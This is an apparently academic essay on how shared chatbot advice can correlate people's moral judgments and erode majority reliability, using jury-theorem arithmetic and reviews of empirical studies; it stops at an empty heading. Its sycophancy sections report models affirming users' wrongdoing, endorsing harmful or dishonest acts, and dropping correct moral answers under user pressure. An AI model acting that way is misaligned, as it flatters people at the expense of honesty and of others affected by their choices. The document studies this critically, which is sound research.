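$$\sum_{k=51}^{101} \binom{101}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{101-k} \approx 0.98$$

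Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 voters were each right only 51% of the time, their majority would be wrong less than once in a billion decisions. They take this implausible result as a sign that something is wrong with the assumptions.

People sometimes vote on moral questions, whether on a hospital ethics committee, in a referendum on euthanasia, or on the Reddit forum where Jason might have asked about his T-shirt. More often there is no vote, but majority opinion still influences which laws pass and what neighbors tolerate.

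### Adding the advisor

All 101 people now have the same advisor, which is right 80% of the time. Each person repeats the advisor's verdict in 30% of her judgments (the copying rate) and judges for herself in the rest, as reliably as before. Theorists have used this model since the late 1980s and usually call the advisor an "opinion leader."

Each person becomes a better judge:

$$0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.66$$

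The majority becomes a worse one. When the advisor is right, each person is right with probability $0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.72$, and the majority is almost certain to be right. When the advisor is wrong, only people who judge for themselves can be right, so the probability falls to $0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.42$. A majority of 101 such people is right only about 5% of the time. Overall,

$$0.8 \times 1.00 + 0.2 \times 0.05 \approx 0.81$$

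The majority was right 98% of the time without the advisor and is right 81% of the time with it. The size of the group matters a great deal here:

| People voting | Majority right, no advisor | Majority right, 30% copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 66% |
| 11 | 75% | 81% |
| 25 | 85% | 83% |
| 101 | 98% | 81% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | 80% |

An ethics committee of 11 would do better with the advisor. The advantage disappears when the committee reaches the low twenties in members, because a group that size can offset most of its own errors, and copying the advisor mainly adds errors that it can't offset. A very large group with the advisor is exactly as reliable as the advisor.

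The damage depends on whether the people who judge for themselves can outvote the copiers when the advisor is wrong. With copying rate $c$ and unaided reliability $p$, each person is then right with probability $(1-c)p$. A large majority stays right only if this is above one half:

$$(1-c)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad c < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

For people who are right 60% of the time, the threshold is $1 - 0.5/0.6$, or one sixth. Dietrich and Spiekermann's literature review, *Jury Theorems*, gives the same formula. Below the threshold, a large enough group overcomes the advisor's mistakes, though a group of 101 still loses some reliability. At a copying rate of 10%, its majority is right about 96% of the time.

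A little extra reliability can make up for some copying. *When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) calculates how much of one offsets the other. If the copying rate is 10%, raising people's unaided reliability from 60% to 65% protects a large majority as well as cutting copying to 2.5% would. With either change, each person is right 58.5% of the time when the advisor is wrong.

A good enough advisor helps even a fairly large group. If the advisor is right 99% of the time and the copying rate is still 30%, the majority of 101 people is right about 99% of the time, up from 98%. But above about 130 people, this advisor makes the majority less reliable, because an independent majority of that size would already be right more than 99% of the time. To help a large group, an advisor must therefore be more reliable than the majority would have been without it, not just more reliable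 than the average person.

### A copying rate from the trolley experiment

Nobody has measured a copying rate for everyday moral questions, but the trolley experiment can supply an illustrative one, though Krügel and colleagues did not make this calculation. The advice effect estimates the share of people who give whichever verdict the chatbot recommends, and these are the people who copy in the copying model. The 38-point effect of ChatGPT's advice on the bridge dilemma therefore implies a copying rate of 0.38 among people who read it. If only a share $u$ of the population consults the chatbot on the same question, the overall copying rate is $0.38u$. On these numbers, the rate would reach one sixth, and a large majority would start to repeat the chatbot's mistakes, once $u$ reached about 44%.

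The 44% threshold depends heavily on its assumptions. If the people whom the researchers excluded had all ignored the advice, the effect would be about 16 points, and the majority in a large group would still be right when the chatbot was wrong, even if everybody consulted it. The 44% also assumes that people are right 60% of the time. The threshold would fall to 24% if they were right 55% of the time and rise to 75% if they were right 70% of the time. If they were right more than about 81% of the time, there would be no threshold. Since nobody knows how reliable people are on moral questions, the calculation can't predict how much consulting it would take to mislead a society's majority. It does show that a majority can go wrong even when most people don't copy the chatbot.

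### What the model leaves out

The copying model rests on several assumptions:

- Exactly one of two answers is right, and everyone is equally likely to find it unaided.
- Without the advisor, people's errors are independent of one another and of the advisor's.
- Everyone who consults the advisor about a case gets the same verdict.
- People copy blindly, as often when the advisor is wrong as when it is right.
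- The copying rate is the same for every question.

The assumption that people are equally reliable matters least, because in a very large group only their average reliability counts, provided that reliability is unrelated to how much people copy. The assumption of a constant copying rate probably makes the model too optimistic. In Kobe, people who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict. If people copy most often on hard questions, they do so where both their unaided reliability and the threshold are lowest.

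Critics of the argument have most reason to attack its assumptions about blind copying and independent errors. Before turning to those assumptions, it helps to have a measure of how much independence a group has lost.

### The effective number of judges

One common measure is the number of independent judges whose average verdict would vary as much as the group's does. If $n$ judges have an average correlation of $r$ between them, that number is

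$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each verdict has variance $v$, the average of $n$ independent verdicts has variance $v/n$. A correlation of $r$ between each pair of verdicts multiplies this by $1+(n-1)r$, so the $n$ judges count as only $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones. This equals $n$ when $r=0$ and falls to one when $r=1$.

Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, shows how to turn a copying rate into a correlation. If the advisor's reliability is $a$ and each person's final reliability is $m$, then

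$$r = \frac{c^2\,a(1-a)}{m(1-m)} = \frac{0.3^2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2}{0.66 \times 0.34} \approx 0.064$$

A correlation of 0.064 is negligible between two people, but it matters in a group of 101, which contains 5,050 pairs, all sharing the same advisor. Under the formula, the 101 people count as 13.6 effective judges. The effective number can never exceed $1/r$, so even a million people would count as fewer than 16.

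Researchers use the measure to check panels of AI models that grade other models' work. The nine graders in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.18 independent graders. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent graders was less than one.

The effective number can mislead when used to calculate how often a majority is right. A majority of 13 independent people who are each right 66% of the time is right about 89% of the time, but a majority of the 101 people in the example is right only 81% of the time. The effective number reflects how much the vote varies from case to case, but not that people's errors cluster in the cases where the advisor is wrong.

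The reliability of a majority also depends on how widely a correlation extends. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a large population can still converge on the right answer when voters are correlated, as long as the average covariance between them becomes small as the population grows. Friends and neighbors can influence each other heavily without violating this condition, because almost all pairs of people in a country of millions are strangers. The condition also holds when voters discuss the question, provided no individual is too influential. A chatbot that a large share of the country consults correlates the judgments of strangers, however large the population is.

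### Deference that keeps people independent

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argues that following a leader need not make people's errors dependent, and that it can make a group more reliable. His example has a leader who is right 80% of the time and two voters, A and B. Without deference, each voter is right 55% of the time. With it, each agrees with the leader 60% of the time and is right 60% of the time. These are the probabilities with deference:

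| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader right | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Leader wrong | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The probability that both voters are right is $0.26 + 0.10 = 0.36$, which equals $0.6 \times 0.6$. So whether one voter is right is statistically independent of whether the other is, even though both defer to the same leader. If 101 people could each improve from 55% to 60% accuracy in this way and all stay independent, their majority's accuracy would rise from 84% to 98%.

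The voters manage this by choosing well when to follow. Estlund imagines someone who votes with the *New York Times* editorials seven times out of ten and believes he can tell which three to reject. If his rejections are no better than random, he adds nothing to the newspaper's judgment, and two readers like him will tend to be wrong together. If he can tell when the paper is wrong, he adds some judgment of his own. Estlund works out how much is needed. When everyone is better than chance, a voter must be right at least as often as he agrees with the leader. The people in the copying model narrowly fail this test, because they agree with their advisor in 69% of cases and are right in 66%.

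Estlund's result for two voters doesn't extend to a crowd. If people are more often right when the leader is right, the leader makes their verdicts agree more often, so they can be independent overall only if something else reduces their agreement by the same amount. In the table, A and B are each right in 62.5% of the cases where the leader is right, so by chance both would be right in 39% of those cases. They are both right in only 32.5%. Estlund's figures for a second example contradict his claim that its voters are independent both when the leader is right and when he is wrong. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right half the time, but both are right 23.75% of the time instead of 25%.

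Two people can easily disagree more often than chance would predict, but not every pair in a group of 101 can, because on a yes-or-no question many of them must give the same answer. If every pair in that group is independent and the reliabilities are those in Estlund's example, each person's chance of being right can be at most about 12 percentage points higher when the leader is right than when he is wrong. With 10,000 people, the limit is about one point. In the copying model, the gap is 30 points. Deference and independence are logically compatible, as Estlund says, but in a large population they can coexist only if the leader's mistakes hardly affect anyone.

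His point about choosing when to follow still holds, because people who copy selectively do less damage than people who copy blindly. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how selective people are across more than 41,000 decisions in which they received AI advice on tasks with known answers, such as diagnosing skin lesions and detecting false headlines. When the AI disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong.

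So people do tell good advice from bad, but not very well. If we apply those rates to 101 people who are right 60% of the time, with an advisor who is right 80% of the time, each person's reliability rises to 68%, but the majority's falls from 98% to 87%. That is still better than the 81% under blind copying. People may do worse on moral questions, because no test like a biopsy shows them afterward which advice they should have rejected.

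### Errors that people already share

Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that voters are not independent even before anyone influences them. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. The economists can still all be wrong together, because they have read the same misleading figures about the banks and learned the same theories for interpreting them. Even weather that gives everyone a headache could make their errors dependent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jury Theorems* adds shared language and shared concepts to these common causes, none of which a secret ballot removes.

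One response is to hold the common causes fixed. Given exactly what the economists read and learned, their remaining errors may well be independent. But then we can no longer assume that each is right more often than not, because a competent economist will usually be wrong when the evidence is seriously misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a fundamental tension. Holding more common causes fixed makes independence more plausible, but it also makes it less plausible that people are reliable in every case.

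They replace the assumption of reliability with a weaker one, which they call a tendency to competence. It requires that cases where people are, say, 70% reliable be at least as common as cases where they are 30% reliable, and likewise for every other pair that adds up to 100%. From this they prove that larger groups are still better than smaller ones, but that even an enormous group remains fallible.

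A chatbot's answer can be one of these common causes, and it can violate even the weaker assumption. In the copying model, people are 72% reliable when the advisor is right and 42% reliable when it is wrong. Their reliability is therefore 8 points below one half in one case in five, and never exactly 8 points above it. That is why 25 people did better than 1,001 in the table of group sizes.

For the argument about chatbots, the more awkward implication concerns people who have never used one. Condorcet's 98% assumes that their moral errors are independent, and culture makes that unlikely. The two sisters who grew up in a house where nobody thought about farm animals had millions of counterparts in other houses. A small amount of this is enough to change the result. Suppose that on four questions in five people's upbringing helps them, and each is right 65% of the time. On the fifth it misleads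 them, and each is right 40% of the time. Their average reliability is still 60%, but here is what happens to a majority of 101:

| | Majority right |
|---|---|
| No advisor | 80% |
| Advisor wrong on one question in five, unrelated to upbringing | 82% |
| Advisor wrong on exactly the questions where upbringing misleads | 80% |

The loss of 17 points disappears, even though the advisor and the copying rate are the same as before. If the advisor's mistakes are unrelated to upbringing, the advisor even helps a little, because it corrects the majority on some questions where upbringing had misled people. The correlation between two people's errors in this example is only about 0.04. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, puts the typical correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, which would make 101 of them worth roughly three to nine independent judges. Moral judgment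 differs from forecasting, partly because moral verdicts are yes or no while forecasters' errors are numbers, but there is no obvious reason to expect people's moral errors to be less correlated than their errors about elections.

This objection weakens the argument more than Estlund's does. The fall from 98% to 81% applies to a population that probably never existed, and a realistic estimate of the harm has to start from how correlated people's errors already are. The remaining concern is about differences between cultures. People who grew up in Lagos, Osaka and Utah share errors with their neighbors, but not all the same ones, so a majority drawn from all three places could still correct some of them. If everyone in those places consulted the same chatbot, they would all share a new source of error.

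The effect on a majority's reliability also depends on whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes people already make. Spiro compared three models' forecasting errors with human ones in five subject areas, using human forecasts made before ChatGPT existed. The models overestimated the likelihood of events most in roughly the same areas as people did, with a correlation of 0.87. He concludes that the models inherited human biases from their training data. With only five subject areas, the correlation could be due to chance (p = 0.053). If the pattern holds for moral questions, models would mostly reinforce errors that people already share, and the majority would become only slightly less reliable. But asking a model for a second opinion would not help people notice those errors, because the model would make them too.

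### Whether agreement among copiers is evidence

When most of a person's friends share a chatbot's view, their agreement may not support it any further, though she may think it does. Alvin Goldman argues this point in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he says. Once we know what the guru thinks, learning that a thousand followers agree gives us no further evidence that he is right, because they would have agreed even if he were wrong.

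Goldman's test divides the probability that a follower agrees with the leader when he is right by the probability that she agrees when he is wrong. For a slavish follower both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1 and her agreement adds no evidence. For someone who ignores the leader and is right 60% of the time, the ratio is $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. People in the copying model agree with a correct advisor 72% of the time and with a mistaken one 58% of the time, a ratio of about 1.24. It takes nearly two of them to provide as much evidence as one person who never consulted the advisor.

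Their verdicts therefore still contain a good deal of information, which a simple majority vote wastes. An observer who knew the chatbot's verdict and the copying rate could correct for the copying. About 58% of people will side with the chatbot even when it is wrong, so she could require at least 66 of the 101 to agree with the chatbot before accepting its verdict. She would then be right about 94% of the time, compared with 81% for the simple majority. Pivato mentions a proof by Kaniovski and Zaigraev that, for one family of correlated voters, a suitable quota completely cancels out the correlation. In practice, nobody knows the copying rate, and people rarely say which of their opinions came from a chatbot.

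Jennifer Lackey replies to Goldman in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that very few people who depend on a source are like the guru's followers. A person can take her view entirely from someone else and still check that he is generally reliable, watch for signs that he is wrong this time, and be ready to drop the view if she sees any. Lackey calls this autonomous dependence. The agreement of a hundred such people is some evidence for their view, because some of them would have objected if the source had said something they had reason to reject.

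How strongly people's agreement supports a chatbot's advice depends on which mistakes they would catch when checking it. In Landes and colleagues' experiments, people turned against AdviceAI's recommendation when its reasons involved fortune-telling squirrels, but its record of useless answers did not weaken its influence. If people generally respond this way, their agreement is good evidence that a chatbot hasn't said anything ridiculous, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't made a plausible mistake, such as leaving out the family's promise to a father who is about to go into a care home.

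### Experiments on crowds

The copying model is only arithmetic, and real people might respond to influence in ways that keep the group reliable. Most experiments on this ask for numerical estimates on questions with known answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions several times, and some could see others' estimates before revising their own. Among those who could, estimates moved closer together, but the group's error did not shrink. The true answer more often ended up near the edge of the group's range, so the estimates would have given an outsider a worse idea of where it lay. People also became more confident, though they had no reason to be.

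In *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), Becker, Brackbill and Centola found that a group's average estimate became more accurate when each person saw the estimates of a few others and nobody was more connected than anyone else. People whose first estimates were good tended to revise them less, so the others moved toward them. But when one person was at the center of the network, the group moved toward that person's estimate and was more likely to lose accuracy.

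These results are compatible because they depend on who influences whom. Lorenz and colleagues showed that influence can remove diversity without removing error. Becker and colleagues showed that influence can also remove error if it comes from many directions and the better-informed people stick to their answers. A popular chatbot is more like the person at the center of the network. An important difference is that the person at the center was an ordinary participant, while a chatbot may know much more than the people who ask it.

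Discussion in small groups can also help. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026) write in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* that averaging the answers that several small groups have agreed on is more accurate than averaging the same number of independent opinions. They repeated the procedure with language models in place of people. Groups made up of different models became more accurate by deliberating, but groups of copies of one model did not. If this carries over to people, discussion will do less to correct a group whose members all start with the same chatbot's answer.

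AI can also join a crowd as one more judge instead of advising everyone in it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a study by Abels and Lenaerts of groups with 2 to 16 members, in which mixtures of people and models did better than either alone. The models were individually more accurate, and the people made more varied mistakes. The same logic applies to forecasting, where a weaker forecaster whose errors differ from everyone else's can add more to a group than a stronger one who makes the same errors as the rest, according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026).

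Spiro looked for signs that AI had already influenced a real crowd, the forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus. He took 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release and measured how far the crowd's forecast moved toward the predictions of three language models. It moved in that direction, but no more than we would expect from people learning the truth as events unfolded. He estimates that the crowd moved 2% of the way toward the models, with a margin of error from 3% away from them to 7% toward them.

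Even 7% is well below one sixth, but the study tells us little about people who ask a chatbot a moral question today. The test came very early. The "after" forecasts begin in February 2023, when ChatGPT was two months old, and Spiro compared them with models that did not exist when the forecasts were made. Metaculus users are also experienced forecasters with a record to protect, and the site uses a median, which a few people copying a chatbot would hardly shift.

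*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment that comes closer to the question. Its 991 participants were given six forecasting questions, such as how many migrants would reach Europe by sea the following month. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. A second group had the same model instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates, and a control group had an older model that gave no forecasts. Compared with the control group's, errors were 24% smaller in the first group and 28% smaller in the second.

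Schoenegger and colleagues had predicted that the assistants would make the groups' combined forecasts worse by pulling everyone toward the same number, but they found no consistent sign of this. When asked directly, the bad assistant overestimated the number of migrants by 471%. The people who used it still did about as well on that question as the control group, so they can't have been copying its forecasts blindly.

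This is some of the best evidence against the copying model, though it comes from questions where an ordinary person may notice that a number is wildly wrong, and a mistaken moral verdict is often harder to notice. Participants could also ask their assistant whatever they liked in up to 25 messages, so two people working on the same question may have received different forecasts.

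## Whether different users get the same advice

In the copying model, an advisor that is wrong about a case is wrong for everyone who asks about it. A real chatbot answers each person separately and usually has only that person's account of what happened. How far its mistakes spread depends on how its answers vary from one user to the next.

The chatbot could give everyone the same fixed verdict, give each person a random verdict, or repeat each person's own view back to them. The table applies these patterns to the same group as before, 101 people who are each right 60% of the time on their own and who copy the chatbot in 30% of their judgments.

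| What the chatbot gives people | Each person right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict for everyone, right 80% of the time | 66% | 81% |
| A separate verdict for each person, right 80% of the time | 66% | over 99.9% |
| A separate coin flip for each person | 57% | 92% |
| Each person's own first verdict | 60% | 98% |

Random mistakes offset one another in a vote, just as people's own independent mistakes do. A chatbot that chooses its advice by a separate coin flip for each user makes every user a worse judge. But the majority is still right more often with that chatbot than with one that is right four times in five and gives everyone the same advice.

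The last row, where an agreeable chatbot seems harmless, is based on the assumption that people's first verdicts are unbiased, but someone asking about her own quarrel usually favors one side.

### How stable a chatbot's verdict is

ChatGPT argued both for and against the sacrifice in December 2022, which looks like the random pattern. Later models answer more consistently. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four models 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. When they repeated a question word for word, the models changed their verdicts only 4% to 13% of the time. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather in the story, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is about what repetition alone would produce.

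Retelling the story in a different voice, with the same facts, made more difference, flipping 24.3% of verdicts. Changing the instructions, for example by asking for the explanation before the verdict, had an even larger effect, and verdicts under two structured formats matched only 67.6% of the time. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers could depend on whether the options were labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)."

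Two people in the same situation will word their questions differently, so some of this instability works like the random pattern and keeps their errors independent. The instability is greatest in morally ambiguous cases, where people presumably most want help. But wording varies at random only among people on the same side of a quarrel. Jason and his sister-in-law are on opposite sides, and they would describe the birthday party differently because each has something to defend.

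### Chatbots that take the user's side

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's actions or views more than they merit. The best-known study of it in personal advice, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. The first set was 3,027 general requests for advice. The second was 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and on average the models affirmed what the poster had done in 51% of them. The third was 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of these acts.

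Cheng and colleagues' headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This figure seems to be the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47), which would make it a difference in percentage points. A relative increase can't be calculated for the Reddit posts, because the human baseline there is zero. The rates for the other two sets leave out replies that took no clear side, so for a typical model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies to general requests for advice counted.

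Maier and colleagues object that Reddit is a poor baseline because its users like to argue. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid online workers as the baseline. Maier and colleagues also applied Cheng's scoring method to transcripts from their donation experiment, in which people and ChatGPT had advised on the same decision. ChatGPT affirmed the user's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisors. Both rarely challenged it (0% and 3%). Reddit users' tendency to argue therefore doesn't fully explain the gap, although the donation experiment involved plans to keep some lottery money, which is not clearly wrong.

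Another objection is that scoring methods can count kindness as flattery. *ELEPHANT* (2025) introduced a widely used test that counts a reply as sycophantic if, for instance, it validates the user's feelings or softens its criticism. *FIGS* (2026) points out that warmth therefore raises the score, even when the reply then tells the user she was wrong.

A two-sided test avoids this problem, because it looks only at verdicts. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, took 1,000 Reddit quarrels in which the community had sided with the person posting, and paired each with a version told by the other party. They asked four models whether the narrator was at fault, with only yes or no allowed. These are the shares of quarrels in which a model cleared both narrators:

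| Model | In the consumer app | Through the programming interface |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 45% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21% | 11% |

Clearing both sides can be consistent, since in some quarrels nobody is at fault, but in these quarrels the community had blamed one side. Still, even the ChatGPT app blamed at least one narrator in more than half of the quarrels, so none of these apps simply tells users what they want to hear.

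Klem and Peters cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which relied mainly on the programming interface, the channel that developers and researchers use to send prompts automatically. For three of the four models, those studies would have underestimated how often the app takes the user's side, and for DeepSeek they would have greatly overestimated it.

Attempts to win a chatbot over don't always work. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva added self-justifying lines such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" to some of the posts, and these often backfired. The sympathy in the other studies probably comes less from the user's stated opinion than from the story, which gives only the user's side.

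Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, told nine models that experts or most people favored one of two answers. On factual questions, the models switched to the favored answer more often when it was correct (40% versus 32%). On moral questions, they switched about 37% of the time either way. If that is right, a user who pushes back on a chatbot's moral advice can talk it out of a good answer as easily as a bad one.

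However, before any pressure, the nine models matched the official moral answers only 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A model that can't identify the official answer can't favor it under pressure. Frontier models do much better on other questions from the same source, as described below, so the even split may reflect this set of questions more than how models handle moral pressure.

### What affirmation does to the person asking

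Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the person at fault in a Reddit dilemma and read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or criticized it. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to affirm users or to disagree with them.

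In the live chats, people who talked to the affirming version felt 25% more in the right than people who talked to the critical one, or about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also 10% less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, taking the initiative or changing their behavior. The effects were larger in the imagined cases, where the sense of being right rose by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other.

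The study had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. Some of the 25% may therefore come from the critical chatbot reducing confidence that people already had. The researchers did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. This suggests that a chatbot that declines to judge may still leave people feeling vindicated.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from a person trusted the source more and rated the reply more highly. Neither the label nor a warmer, more humanlike style significantly changed how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends.

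Participants rated affirming replies as better, put more trust in the chatbot that gave them, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some described it as "objective" or "fair." In the donation experiment, people also rated advisors as less manipulative the more those advisors agreed with them. These results suggest that users may not discount flattery, since they would have to recognize it first.

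Affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. People who read them could have sensibly weighed every reason they knew of and still reached the wrong conclusion, like the family who never heard about the promise to the father.

### Errors that all lean toward self-excuse

Suppose Jason and his sister-in-law both ask a chatbot about the T-shirt, and it tells each of them they did nothing wrong. Each is now surer of being right, so their verdicts are further apart than before. Sycophancy therefore biases people in the same direction, toward excusing themselves, without making them agree with one another.

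Whether a majority can offset such errors depends on who is in it. Suppose 101 people have each read a partner's private messages, and all of them were wrong to do so. Unaided, each has a 60% chance of admitting they were wrong. If they copy the chatbot in 30% of their judgments, and it always tells them they did nothing wrong, its effect on this group is the same as that of a shared advisor that is always wrong. A majority would then admit they were wrong only about 5% of the time.

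The people whose messages were read also ask chatbots, which tell them they are right to be upset. If both groups vote in similar numbers, their biases largely cancel out. But many disputes are less evenly matched. For example, a town has more tenants than landlords, and the animals in the earlier example about food can't vote or consult a chatbot.

Real chatbots affirm wrongdoers only some of the time, and the pattern matters as much as the rate. Suppose a chatbot affirms 51% of people who have done something wrong. If it decides separately for each user, a majority of 101 people who have all done the same thing will still condemn the act about 91% of the time. If it instead affirms everyone for about half of all kinds of wrongdoing and nobody for the rest, the majority will misjudge nearly all of the first half. Models mostly give the same answer to the same story, so real chatbots probably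 fall somewhere between these extremes.

### What a model recommends alone and in conversation

The donation experiment shows how much a user can change the advice. When Maier and colleagues gave ChatGPT the decision with no user involved, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. It did so whether they asked it to decide as a participant or to recommend a sum as an advisor. In live conversations with users, its suggestions averaged £36.70, while human advisors' suggestions averaged £35.90.

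The AI advisor's suggestions varied from user to user about as much as the human advisors' did, with standard deviations of £18.40 and £16.30. Someone who had seen only the 20 trials would have expected it to give every user the same extreme advice.

Maier and colleagues think the human advisors resembled the people they advised because they came from the same population, while ChatGPT resembled them because it accommodated their views. That seems likely, since each participant had settled on a provisional sum before the chat. A close match between each participant's provisional sum and the sum ChatGPT suggested would be stronger evidence than the averages, which also cover only the 64% of conversations in which ChatGPT named a sum.

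Most evidence about models' moral views comes from questions asked in isolation. These tests are a reasonable guide to the reply a user gets to a single bare question, but a poor guide to longer conversations in which users reveal what they want. A leaning that looks uniform in the tests may be much weaker in those conversations. The same doubt applies to most of the comparisons between models below.

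### Whether several models amount to several opinions

A careful user might ask Claude and Gemini as well as ChatGPT. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli tested nine graders from seven developers and found that together they were worth about two independent judges. The corresponding figures for human annotators on the same three sets of questions were between 4.0 and 5.8, so people's errors were also correlated, but much less.

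The best single model did about as well as the whole panel of nine on one set of questions and better on the other two. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time on the main set, while nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The questions were about language, such as whether one sentence follows from another, so the results may not carry over to moral cases.

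Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, provide a moral comparison. They gave 500 short cases to human annotators and to several models, asking for example whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable. Three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2) each matched the majority of the human annotators about 89% of the time. If their departures from that majority were independent, any two of the models should disagree with each other on about

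$$2 \times 0.89 \times 0.11 \approx 0.20$$

or 20% of the cases. They disagreed on only 9%. It follows that two models departed from the human majority together on about 7% of the cases, compared with roughly 1% if their departures were independent.

Some of this overlap has ordinary causes. People and models both make mistakes on hard cases, and when two models reject the majority verdict of three annotators, the annotators may be wrong. People also agreed with one another 88% of the time, nearly as often as the models did (91%). On fairly clear cases like these, the verdicts of three models vary about as much as those of three people.

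In a study by Machidon and colleagues, AI models gave more similar reasons for their moral judgments than people did. Both chose from a list of principles, such as harm, promise-keeping and gratitude, to explain why an act was wrong. On a scale from 0 (no principles in common) to 1 (identical choices), the overlap averaged 0.69 between two models and 0.42 between two people. Someone who consults three models will therefore hear fewer kinds of reasons than someone who consults three friends.

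*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) also suggests that models leave out similar points. It compares the points people and models consider important in 100 moral dilemmas. For every model, points about consequences, harm or benefit made up a larger share of what only people raised than of what only the model raised. The reverse was true of points about practical wisdom or framing. The dilemmas weren't a random sample, so the size of the difference may not be typical. But if models miss the same kinds of points, asking another model won't supply them.

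### Biases that models share

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) looked for errors that would count as errors under any moral theory. They gave 22 dilemmas to four models and to 285 Americans, then reworded dilemmas to vary whether the same choice required action or inaction, and whether it required a "yes" or a "no." A consistent judge should choose the same outcome regardless of the wording.

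Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. They also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased, a bias the human participants didn't show. Both patterns recurred in dilemmas adapted from Reddit. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, found the preference for "no" in every model except GPT-4o.

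Of these two biases, the preference for inaction pushes everyone the same way. If a thousand nurses each ask whether to report a dangerous colleague, too many will be told to wait. The effect of a preference for "no" depends on the wording, so a nurse who asks "Should I report her?" and one who asks "Should I stay out of it?" may get opposite advice. If people used both wordings equally often, the errors would fall in both directions. But most people probably ask whether to do the thing they are considering, so a preference for "no" would also push most of them toward inaction.

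The biases may have a common source. Cheung and colleagues compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and found both biases in the version trained as a chatbot, but not in the version before that training. If other companies train their chatbots in similar ways, competition between them won't remove the biases. But this comparison covered only one model family, and all the models in the study are now old. Maier told Dolan that it was still unclear how much such biased advice sways people.

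The models were also more altruistic than people in problems that set self-interest against the good of a group. ChatGPT's readiness to give away all £97 is consistent with this finding, but that generosity disappeared once there was a user in the conversation, so the models' altruism may also depend on whether a user is present.

Other studies find differences between models. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) gave models dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The models' preferences differed, and a single model's preferences varied with the language of the question. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas involving protected characteristics, and found that open-source models favored marginalized groups more strongly than closed ones did. Both studies made models choose between people with different traits, which users rarely ask chatbots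 to do. Still, the results show that some moral leanings differ between models, and that people who ask in different languages may get different errors.

A user who consults several models sees only whether they agree. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisors should disagree. With 20 advisors who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet at least two advisors dissent from the rest in 61% of cases. Some disagreement is therefore normal among good advisors, and too little can be a sign that they share their errors. When the advisors are unanimous, the user cannot tell from their agreement alone whether they are all right or all wrong.

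### Personalization

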